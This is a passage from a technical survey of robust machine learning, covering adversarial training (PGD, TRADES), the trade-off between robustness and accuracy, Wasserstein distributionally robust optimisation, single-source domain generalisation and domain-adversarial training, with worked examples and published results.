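The argument also depends on deep networks being almost linear near an input. Goodfellow and colleagues think they are, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, so any straight line through the input space divides into segments on which the network is exactly linear, and they found a way to compute these segments. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign perturbation crossed many segments, and tended to cross more than a line in a random direction. On average, the gradient at the image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250%. Networks trained to be robust were more linear, with up to five times fewer segments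 for the same change in input.

This refutes the claim that a network is close to linear over the whole step. But the fast gradient sign method doesn't require that, because the loss rises as long as the gradients along the line agree, on balance, with the direction of the step. Some of the other evidence for the linear view also stands. Perturbations computed for one model often fool others, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified a perturbed digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Linear behaviour probably helps explain adversarial examples, particularly why perturbations transfer between models, but it is not sufficient to produce them and does not accurately describe deep networks.

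### From one step to many

One-step training can fail because the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the perturbed training images lie only at the corners of the permitted region. Suppose that in some direction the loss is low at the original image and at distance $\varepsilon$, but high halfway between. One-step training would miss this peak, while an attacker who took several smaller steps could find it.

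*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports such a failure at large budgets. Networks trained on one-step perturbations overfitted to them, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to iterated attacks. The paper calls this label leaking and attributes it to the narrow range of perturbations the one-step method produces. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to work about as well as many steps.

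The paper's remedy is to solve the inner maximisation of the worst-case objective more thoroughly, with projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats a small gradient-sign step of size $\eta$ and, after each one, moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest allowed value:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for that correction. The full training procedure is as follows.

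```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of examples (x, y)
    for each example in the batch:
        x' = x + random noise between -ε and ε in each pixel
        repeat K times:
            g  = gradient of L(x', y) with respect to x'
            x' = x' + η · sign(g)
            clip each pixel of x' to within ε of x and to the valid range
    change the weights to lower the average of L(x', y) over the batch
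```

The settings were $\varepsilon=0.3$, $K=40$ and $\eta=0.01$ for MNIST, and $\varepsilon=8/255$, $K=7$ and $\eta=2/255$ for CIFAR-10. The network trains only on perturbed images, unlike with the earlier mixed objective.

Since the inner problem is nonconvex, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. The paper conjectures that no gradient-based attack will find much worse perturbations than PGD does, which is plausible but unproven. For the outer problem, it relies on Danskin's theorem, which guarantees under smoothness conditions that the gradient computed at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Real networks do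 not quite meet these conditions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in training.

The MNIST network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, so testing with one step alone would have overstated its robustness by about 10 points. Very small networks that could learn the task from clean examples failed under PGD training, predicting the same class for every input.

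### TRADES: setting a price on robustness

If a classifier errs on some permitted perturbation of an input, either it was already wrong on the clean input, or it was right but the input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore split the robust error into the clean error plus a boundary error. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

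$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on clean inputs. The second, with weight $1/\lambda$, penalises any change in the prediction under perturbation. PGD training compares the perturbed prediction with the true label, whereas TRADES compares it with the clean prediction, so the second term can also use unlabelled images. The inner maximisation again uses PGD. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because at the image itself the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

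Zhang and colleagues varied the weight and measured accuracy against PGD, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 adds only another 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changes.

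With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for PGD training under the same attack. An older method in the comparison, which penalises changes in the prediction under random Gaussian noise, kept clean accuracy at 94.6% but had only 0.15% robust accuracy, much like the random-noise controls on MNIST.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

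Zhang and colleagues give an example in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true label switches every $\varepsilon$. The correct classifier makes no clean errors, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of one with the opposite label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%. The example is limited because the perturbations change the true label, and the robust error then counts the correct new answer as a mistake. If inputs with different labels were always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, giving each input the label of its nearest class would be perfectly accurate and robust.

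Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues give a better example. In a simplified version, one feature equals the label (+1 or −1) for 95% of inputs and its opposite for the rest. Another 10,000 features each equal 0.03 times the label plus independent noise of standard deviation 1. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. A perturbation with $\varepsilon=0.06$ can change the 0.03 to −0.03 in all of them, which reduces the accuracy of the average to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the perturbation. In this example the most accurate classifier is not robust, and more data would not make it robust.

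Real images may be only partly like this. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the trade-off at least partly to a shortage of data. Its method uses an ordinarily trained model to label additional unlabelled inputs, then trains the robust model to match those labels on both clean and perturbed versions. The improvement in clean accuracy on MNIST also counts against the idea that robustness always reduces it.

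Adversarial training has so far substantially reduced accuracy on clean photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with published results for ordinary ones. Compared with ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, at the usual perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 respectively. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than 10, it was 14.0 points lower. Bunzel presents this comparison as isolating the effect of adversarial training, which is a little too strong, because the models also differ in training recipe and sometimes in training data. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

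The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, partly because of better architectures. Some of the early loss in clean accuracy was therefore due to the methods used. Researchers are still trying to narrow the gap further, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its approach with nine others from the previous five years. The evidence supports a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness for current methods on photographs, but it does not show how much of that trade-off is unavoidable.

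### Computation, overfitting and generated data

Every PGD step requires another gradient computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training iteration with the usual ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Adversarially trained networks can also overfit, learning to resist perturbations of their training images but not those of new images, just as they can memorise labels. A network may also adapt to the particular attack used in training, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that robustness to PGD might not carry over to unknown attacks. The stopping rule of Goodfellow and colleagues, which tracked the error on perturbed validation images, partly remedies the first problem. Because of the second, robustness should be tested with several different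 attacks.

More training data helps, and image generators can supply it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, which itself has only 50,000 training images. They then fitted a formula for the loss,

$$\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. A larger network or more images reduces the first two terms but not $E$, which only better images can lower. Their best network trained on 300 million generated images and reached a robust accuracy of 74%, 3 points above the previous record.

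The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the network and dataset become. In a small study, people also reached only about 90% on the perturbed images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original class. A budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to violate the assumption that perturbations keep the label, at least on such small pictures, so a robust accuracy of 100% would not be a sensible goal. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

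### The best results as of 2026

Measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Zhang and colleagues list five defences that had seemed to work because they hid useful gradients from the attacker. Stronger attacks reduced these defences' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 0% and 15%. The standard test is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and an attack that uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack for its rankings and also accepts attacks designed against a particular model. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven robust ImageNet networks have accuracies 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

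According to Bunzel, the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, is 75.28%, achieved by a network with 93.6% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, at 74%. The two networks have the same architecture, but the higher figure comes from a method that modifies a robust network after training.

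The highest robust accuracy reported on ImageNet is well above the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard, whose newest models date from 2024. Bunzel gives that best result as 62.12% at a budget of 4/255, with 78.8% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack, with 83.9% clean accuracy, from training a very large network on web-scale data. The highest reported figure is 71.54%, from a 2025 conference paper, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presumably at the same budget. Robust accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10 than for the leaderboard's ImageNet models, but this doesn't show which task is harder, because the CIFAR-10 budget is twice as large.

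### Perturbations outside the training set

All of these records cover only perturbations within the stated budget. Brightening a whole photograph by 2% of the brightness range exceeds a budget of 4/255, and so does changing a single pixel by five brightness levels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* shows that accuracy on MNIST falls sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3.

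Protection also weakens when the attacker faces a different kind of limit. The best network of Wang and colleagues has 71.0% accuracy when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, and 70.4% when it applies to the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Accuracy drops to 46.7% when the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels drastically. These comparisons depend on how large a perturbation each test allows, since there is no natural way to equate limits measured in different norms. Still, the pattern is common, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms across ten networks.

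The choice of architecture can reduce the problem. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the usual division of raw pixels into separate patches with a few convolutional layers, which scan the image with small overlapping filters. This made the networks more robust to the perturbations used in training and to perturbations limited in norms not used in training.

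## Worst-case shifts of the whole data distribution

Adversarial training limits how far each training example may move. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) limits how far the data distribution as a whole may move, and minimises the worst expected loss within that limit:

$$\min_f\;\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the training sample, treated as a distribution with probability $1/n$ on each example. $D$ is a distance between distributions, and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball of permitted distributions around $\hat P$. One advantage of the method, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), is that if the true distribution lies inside the ball, the expected loss under it cannot exceed the worst-case loss.

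### The cost of moving probability

The usual choice of $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving probability around until one distribution has become the other. Moving a unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$ costs $c(z,z')$. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability goes from each place to each other place, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,[c(z,z')].$$

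Suppose $P$ has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, $Q$ has half at 0 and half at 3, and the cost is the squared distance. The optimal plan leaves the half at 0 in place and moves the half at 1 to 3, for a total cost of $\tfrac12\times 2^2=2$. Moving the half at 0 to 3 and the half at 1 to 0 would cost 5.

A Wasserstein ball around a training sample contains reweighted versions of the sample and also distributions that include new inputs. Balls defined by some other measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, contain only the reweighted versions, because these measures compare only how much probability two distributions give to the same points.

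Researchers often set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so that only inputs move. Every distribution in a ball of finite radius then has the same class frequencies as the training data, so this form of DRO gives no guarantee under label shift.

### A budget shared across the dataset

With squared Euclidean cost, a radius of 1 lets an adversary move examples by an average squared distance of 1, and it can move some further than others. Suppose a classifier labels 100 examples correctly and its decision boundary is 3 units from each of them. If no example may move more than 1 unit, as in adversarial training, all 100 stay correct. If only the average is limited, the squared distances can add up to 100, and moving one example across the boundary uses $3^2=9$ of that total. The adversary can therefore make the classifier mislabel 11 examples.

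Moves that stay within separate budgets of 1 also stay within the shared budget, so a guarantee for the shared budget covers both cases, while a guarantee for separate budgets does not necessarily cover the shared one.

### A price in place of a radius

Finding the worst distribution in a ball is intractable for a deep network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the fixed radius and charge the adversary a price $\gamma$ for each unit of transport cost:

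$$\min_f\;\sup_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x),y)]-\gamma W_c(Q,\hat P)\Big\}.$$

Both the loss and the transport cost are averages over the moved examples, so the adversary can solve the problem one example at a time. The supremum equals the training average of

$$\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i)=\max_x\big\{\ell(f(x),y_i)-\gamma\,c(x,x_i)\big\}.$$

Training resembles projected gradient descent with a penalty instead of a hard limit. For each example, it runs 15 steps of gradient ascent to search for the input that maximises the bracketed expression, then updates the weights to lower the loss there. The penalty weight is the same for every example, so those whose loss rises steeply move further, as they would under a shared budget. A high penalty weight corresponds to a small ball.

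The search is still difficult if the bracket has many peaks, so Sinha and colleagues require a smooth loss. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The upward curvature of the loss is then at most $L$, while the penalty $-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2$ has a downward curvature of $2\gamma$. When $2\gamma>L$, the bracket is concave with a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. (The paper's condition is stricter, roughly $\gamma>L$, because it covers every cost function with a curvature of at least 1.)

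This condition excludes ReLU networks, which have kinks and for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. It also restricts the method to small balls. On MNIST, the bracket was concave for 98% of the training images at the penalty used in the main experiment. At half that penalty, concavity failed for more than 10% of them, and the method became a heuristic like other forms of adversarial training.

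### A linear example

Let the loss be $w\cdot x$ and the cost the squared distance. The adversary chooses a displacement $\delta$ to maximise $w\cdot\delta-\gamma\|\delta\|^2$. Setting the derivative $w-2\gamma\delta$ to zero gives

$$\delta=\frac{w}{2\gamma},\qquad w\cdot\delta=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\gamma},\qquad \gamma\|\delta\|^2=\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\gamma}.$$

Every example moves by the same amount, which raises the loss by $\|w\|^2/(2\gamma)$. The transport penalty subtracts half of that increase, so the penalised worst-case loss rises by $\|w\|^2/(4\gamma)$.

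With $w=(3,4)$ and $\gamma=2.5$, each example moves by $(0.6,0.8)$, a distance of 1. The loss rises by 5 and the transport penalty is 2.5, so the penalised loss rises by 2.5.

### What the certificate guarantees

For any radius $\rho$, Sinha and colleagues prove that with high probability the expected loss under every distribution within $\rho$ of the true source distribution is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i)+\epsilon_n,$$

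where $\epsilon_n$ allows for the limited size of the training sample. In the linear example, the first two terms allow the loss to rise by $2.5\rho+2.5$, while the largest possible rise is $5\sqrt\rho$. At $\rho=1$, the radius that the adversary reached in training, both are 5. At $\rho=4$, the certificate allows 12.5 and the largest possible rise is 10. The bound is valid at every radius but tight only at the one reached in training.

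The certificate covers the average loss over a distribution, whereas randomised smoothing certifies the prediction for a single input. The paper acknowledges that $\epsilon_n$ may be too large for practical use with deep networks, and its plots of the certificate omit the term.

In tests on MNIST, the method kept clean accuracy at 99% or more and resisted small perturbations better than the other forms of adversarial training, but it resisted large ones less well. A second experiment, closer to a natural shift, trained a simulated controller to balance a pole on a cart while an adversary perturbed the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller was then tested under different physics. An ordinary controller kept the pole up for an average of 150 steps when the pole's mass was doubled, 245 when its length was halved and 190 when gravity was five times as strong. The robust controller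 averaged 334, 400 and 399, out of a maximum of 400. The perturbations suited the shift because changed physics also disturbs the angle and velocity. But the experiment had no control with random perturbations, so it does not show that the perturbations had to be adversarial.

### Fictitious examples from one source domain

Small movements in pixel space seldom resemble a new camera or a new style of drawing. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) therefore measure distance in the network's last hidden layer. If $g(x)$ denotes the features of $x$, the transport cost is $\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2$, or infinity if the labels differ. Colouring a greyscale digit changes many pixels but may hardly change the features. However, the ball now depends on the network. If the network gives two different digits similar features, turning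 one into the other has a low transport cost, and the copied label becomes wrong.

The procedure starts with labelled data from a single source domain and alternates between two phases:

```
repeat K times:
    fit the model to the current dataset for a while
    for each of n examples (x, y) drawn from the dataset:
        change x by gradient ascent on
            loss(x, y) − γ · (feature distance from the starting x)
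        add the changed x, with label y, to the dataset
train the model on the enlarged dataset
```

Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the altered examples stay in the dataset, and later rounds can move them further. For a small feature change, the penalised loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus $\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2/(2\gamma)$, where $\nabla_z\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the features. (The main text prints $1/\gamma$, but the proof in the appendix gives $1/(2\gamma)$.)

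Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other sets of digits. These are the accuracies with $\gamma=1$ and four rounds:

| Test set | ERM | With fictitious examples |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| USPS (scanned postal digits) | 78.9% | 76.8% |

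Accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points on the three unfamiliar-looking sets and fell by 2 points on USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. All 44 combinations of penalty and number of rounds tested in the paper did worse than ERM on USPS, though often by less than the variation between runs. The paper's explanation is that training for the worst case favours distant domains over near ones.

The penalty weight $\gamma$ made surprisingly little difference. With four rounds, Volpi and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, and accuracy on SVHN stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend. If the method worked by protecting a ball of a particular size, changing $\gamma$ ten-billionfold should matter more. When $\gamma$ is small, the limit of 15 gradient steps probably restricts the movement more than the penalty does.

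They also trained networks to label every pixel in rendered driving scenes, each on one location in one season, time of day or type of weather. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Networks trained on motorway scenes improved in all 50 combinations of training condition and test scene. For example, the overlap on night scenes in a city rose from 13.9% to 24.8% for a network trained on the motorway at night. But a network trained on the same city in spring got worse in nine of its ten tests.

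### Later single-source methods

Newer methods search over more realistic changes. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AdvST, which adversarially chooses the settings of standard image augmentations. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a new learning-rate rule to AdvST, based on the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly a tiny change to the network's weights grows or shrinks during training. A negative exponent means such changes die out. The rule lowers the learning rate whenever the exponent rises, with the aim of keeping the exponent just below zero.

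The main test is PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, divided into photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on one style and is tested on the other three, and the score is the average over the four choices of source. OfficeHome and DomainNet are harder benchmarks with 65 and 345 classes. Every result here uses ResNet-18, a fairly small image network:

| Training method | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
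|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.80% | 43.60% | 23.77% |
| Method of Volpi and colleagues | 61.11% | 44.75% | 24.26% |
| AdvST | 67.06% | 52.60% | 27.22% |
| AdvST with the Lyapunov rule | 69.46% | 54.38% | 28.15% |

AdvST alone accounts for 9.26 points of the 11.66-point gain over ERM on PACS, and the Lyapunov rule adds the other 2.40. Added to the method of Volpi and colleagues, the rule gains only 0.52 points. It helps more when data are scarce, adding 9.47 points to AdvST on a tenth of the PACS training data. The rule can only lower the learning rate, so an ordinary decreasing schedule would be a natural control, but the published comparison of optimisers does not list one. Replacing ResNet-18 with the much deeper ResNet-152 also raises the score, from 69.46% to 75.34%.

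The ERM baseline is also uncertain. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses ResNet-18 on PACS, but reports 49.34% for ERM and 46.60% for its own network trained only on the source images. The three baselines differ by up to 11.2 points, almost as much as the gain reported for the Lyapunov method. The paper's table also includes methods from 2023 and 2024 that score 69.86% and 71.12%, which Zhang and colleagues leave out. The 69.46% was therefore good, but not the best available.

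Xu and colleagues reach 72.72% by generating training images with a pretrained text-to-image model. They learn a prompt for each class, then search for style prompts that differ from those already used. This adversarial search adds 6.4 points. Simply prompting the model for photographs of each class raises the score from 46.60% to 58.78%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the case where the source images are sketches, in which accuracy rises from 27.5% to 66.9%, presumably because photographs are one of the target domains. The text-to-image model thus adds information about the shift that is missing from the source data. *PAPT++* (2026) uses the current classifier to steer a diffusion model towards images that are difficult to classify, retrains on them and repeats, much as Volpi and colleagues did without a pretrained generator.

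### Does the real shift lie inside the ball?

Heidari and colleagues compare single-source augmentation to a lottery, because models do well on target domains that happen to resemble the augmented data and badly on others. The digit results fit this description. The network classified only 33.5% of house numbers correctly, and it would have done far better if they had been inside a ball on which it had learned to keep its loss low.

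A larger radius covers more shifts but makes the predictor more cautious. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on the excess loss in the target domain that reflect both effects. The bound for ERM grows with the distance between source and target. The bound for DRO grows only with the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball, but it has a second term that increases with the radius. If the target is 5 units from the source, a radius of 3 leaves 2 units uncovered, and any radius above 5 adds caution without covering more of this shift. Choosing a sensible radius therefore requires some knowledge of the shift. Because these are upper bounds, they do not prove that DRO beats ERM on a given problem.

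In practice, according to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), researchers choose the radius by validation or treat it as a tunable setting. Validation on source data can show which radius best prevents overfitting, but not how far the target distribution will be from the source.

In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) tested whether a ball large enough to contain the true distribution can still give a useful predictor. They trained robust logistic regression on small labelled samples from public two-class datasets. With 20 labelled cases from a breast cancer dataset, the best radius was about 1% of the distance to the test distribution. When they made the ball just large enough to contain the true distribution, the classifier gave both classes equal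 probability on all but one of the datasets, even with 1,000 labelled examples, so its guarantee was no better than guessing. Smaller balls gave useful classifiers but little protection against distributions even slightly outside them.

The training and test data in these experiments came from the same source, so the distances reflect only the limited size of the samples. A real shift would usually require an even larger ball. The results show that one cannot simply enlarge the ball until it is safe, although they are for logistic regression with distances between raw inputs, and a distance between learned features might do better.

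*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites evidence that robust-learning methods, including DRO, are ineffective on real shifts in tabular data. The paper studies shifts in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. A ball of distributions reached by small input movements with fixed labels may not contain anything close to these shifts.

Frogner and colleagues propose using unlabelled examples to exclude from the ball every distribution whose inputs do not look like the real ones. They also restrict the class frequencies to a plausible range. With the same radius as before, this gave informative classifiers and guarantees on every dataset, given enough labelled examples. Protecting against a shift, though, would require unlabelled examples from the target domain.

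## Domain-adversarial training: features that hide where the data came from

Domain-adversarial training uses unlabelled target-domain examples to make a network's internal features look alike in the source and target domains. A bound on the target error justifies this approach.

### A bound on the target error

Let $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target inputs that a two-class predictor $h$ gets wrong, and let $\mathcal H$ be the set of predictors available to the learner. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for every $h$ in $\mathcal H$,

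$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\beta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the lowest value of $R_S(h')+R_T(h')$ that any single predictor $h'$ in $\mathcal H$ can reach. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two predictors can differ between the domains:

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\mathbb P_S\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big]-\mathbb P_T\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big]\Big|.$$

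To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the predictor that attains $\beta$. If $h$ errs on a target input, then either $h^*$ errs there too or the two disagree, so $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in the target domain. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$, by the definition of $d$. In the source domain they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, which happens on at most a fraction $R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$ of inputs. Adding these up gives the bound. Finite samples add a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

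Suppose the source error is 2% and $\beta$ is 3%. The upper bound on the target error is then 15% if $d=0.2$, but 95% if $d=1.8$, which is too loose to be useful.

The learner can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the divergence from unlabelled data, but $\beta$ depends on target labels, so the method relies on the assumption that $\beta$ is small. In the textbook example where the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips, the divergence is zero but $\beta$ is 1, so the bound is useless.

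### Measuring the divergence with a classifier

To estimate the divergence, train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and measure its error $e$ on equal numbers of new inputs from each. Suppose it answers "target" for a share $a$ of the source inputs and a share $b$ of the target inputs. Its error is $e=\tfrac12(a+1-b)$, so $b-a=1-2e$. Twice this difference is the estimate:

$$\hat d=2(1-2e).$$

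A classifier with 5% error gives $\hat d=1.8$, close to the maximum of 2. A classifier that can only guess has 50% error and gives $\hat d=0$.

The estimate can be too low, because another classifier might separate the domains better. Even for linear classifiers, finding the best one is computationally intractable. The classifier also has to be flexible enough to pick out the inputs on which two label predictors disagree, since the bound depends on those. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, suggest that one way to guarantee this is to build the domain classifier from two copies of the label predictor, followed by a small network that compares their answers. Their experiments used simpler domain classifiers, whose design they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

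A low divergence is no use if the features have lost the information needed for the task. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, show this with a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features:

| Features | Estimated divergence | Error on biomedical text |
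|---|---|---|
| Original (3 million yes-or-no features) | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations based on words common in both domains | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Random combinations made the domains almost impossible to tell apart, but they also made nouns hard to tell from verbs. The third set kept the divergence low and preserved the information needed for the task. It came from a heuristic, and the paper proposed a method that would minimise the divergence and the source error directly.

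### Three networks and one reversed gradient

Domain-adversarial training does this for neural networks. Let $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ be the weights of the feature extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier. Ganin and colleagues combine the label loss $L_y$ and the domain loss $L_d$ in one objective:

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}L_y^i(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}L_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i\in T}L_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)\Big),$$

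where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of source and target examples. Training looks for a saddle point, where $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ minimise $E$ while $\theta_d$ maximises it. Because of the minus sign, maximising $E$ over $\theta_d$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. The feature extractor has to keep the label loss low and the domain loss high, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

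Ordinary training software only minimises. Ganin and Lempitsky's solution is a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. It passes the features on unchanged, but when the gradient of the domain loss comes back through it, it multiplies that gradient by $-\lambda$. With learning rate $\mu$, the image experiments follow this procedure:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw 64 labelled source inputs and 64 unlabelled target inputs
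    compute the features of all 128 inputs
    L_y = average label loss on the source inputs
    L_d = average domain loss on the source inputs
          + average domain loss on the target inputs
    label predictor:    θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_y/∂θ_y
    domain classifier:  θ_d ← θ_d − μ · ∂L_d/∂θ_d
    reversal layer:     multiply the gradient of L_d by −λ
    feature extractor:  θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
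```

(In one formula, Ganin and colleagues put a minus sign before the domain loss as well as using the reversal layer. This would train the domain classifier to fail and the features to help it. The formula in Ganin and Lempitsky's paper has the correct plus sign.)

Suppose that, for one weight in the feature extractor, the label loss has slope 0.3 and the domain loss has slope 0.5. With $\lambda=0.2$, the combined slope is $0.3-0.1=0.2$, so the weight decreases, which lowers the label loss. With $\lambda=1$, the combined slope is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, so the weight increases, which makes the domains harder to tell apart but raises the label loss.

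Early in training the domain classifier is unreliable, so its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore start with $\lambda=0$ and raise it as training progresses from $p=0$ to $p=1$:

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1.$$

This gives 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 by halfway. The schedule applies only to the feature extractor, and the domain classifier learns at the full rate from the start.

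### The link to generative adversarial networks

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, a discriminator is trained to distinguish real data from a generator's samples. The domain classifier is similarly trained to distinguish features from two domains. The generator can only move its samples towards a fixed set of data, whereas the feature extractor can move the features from both domains.

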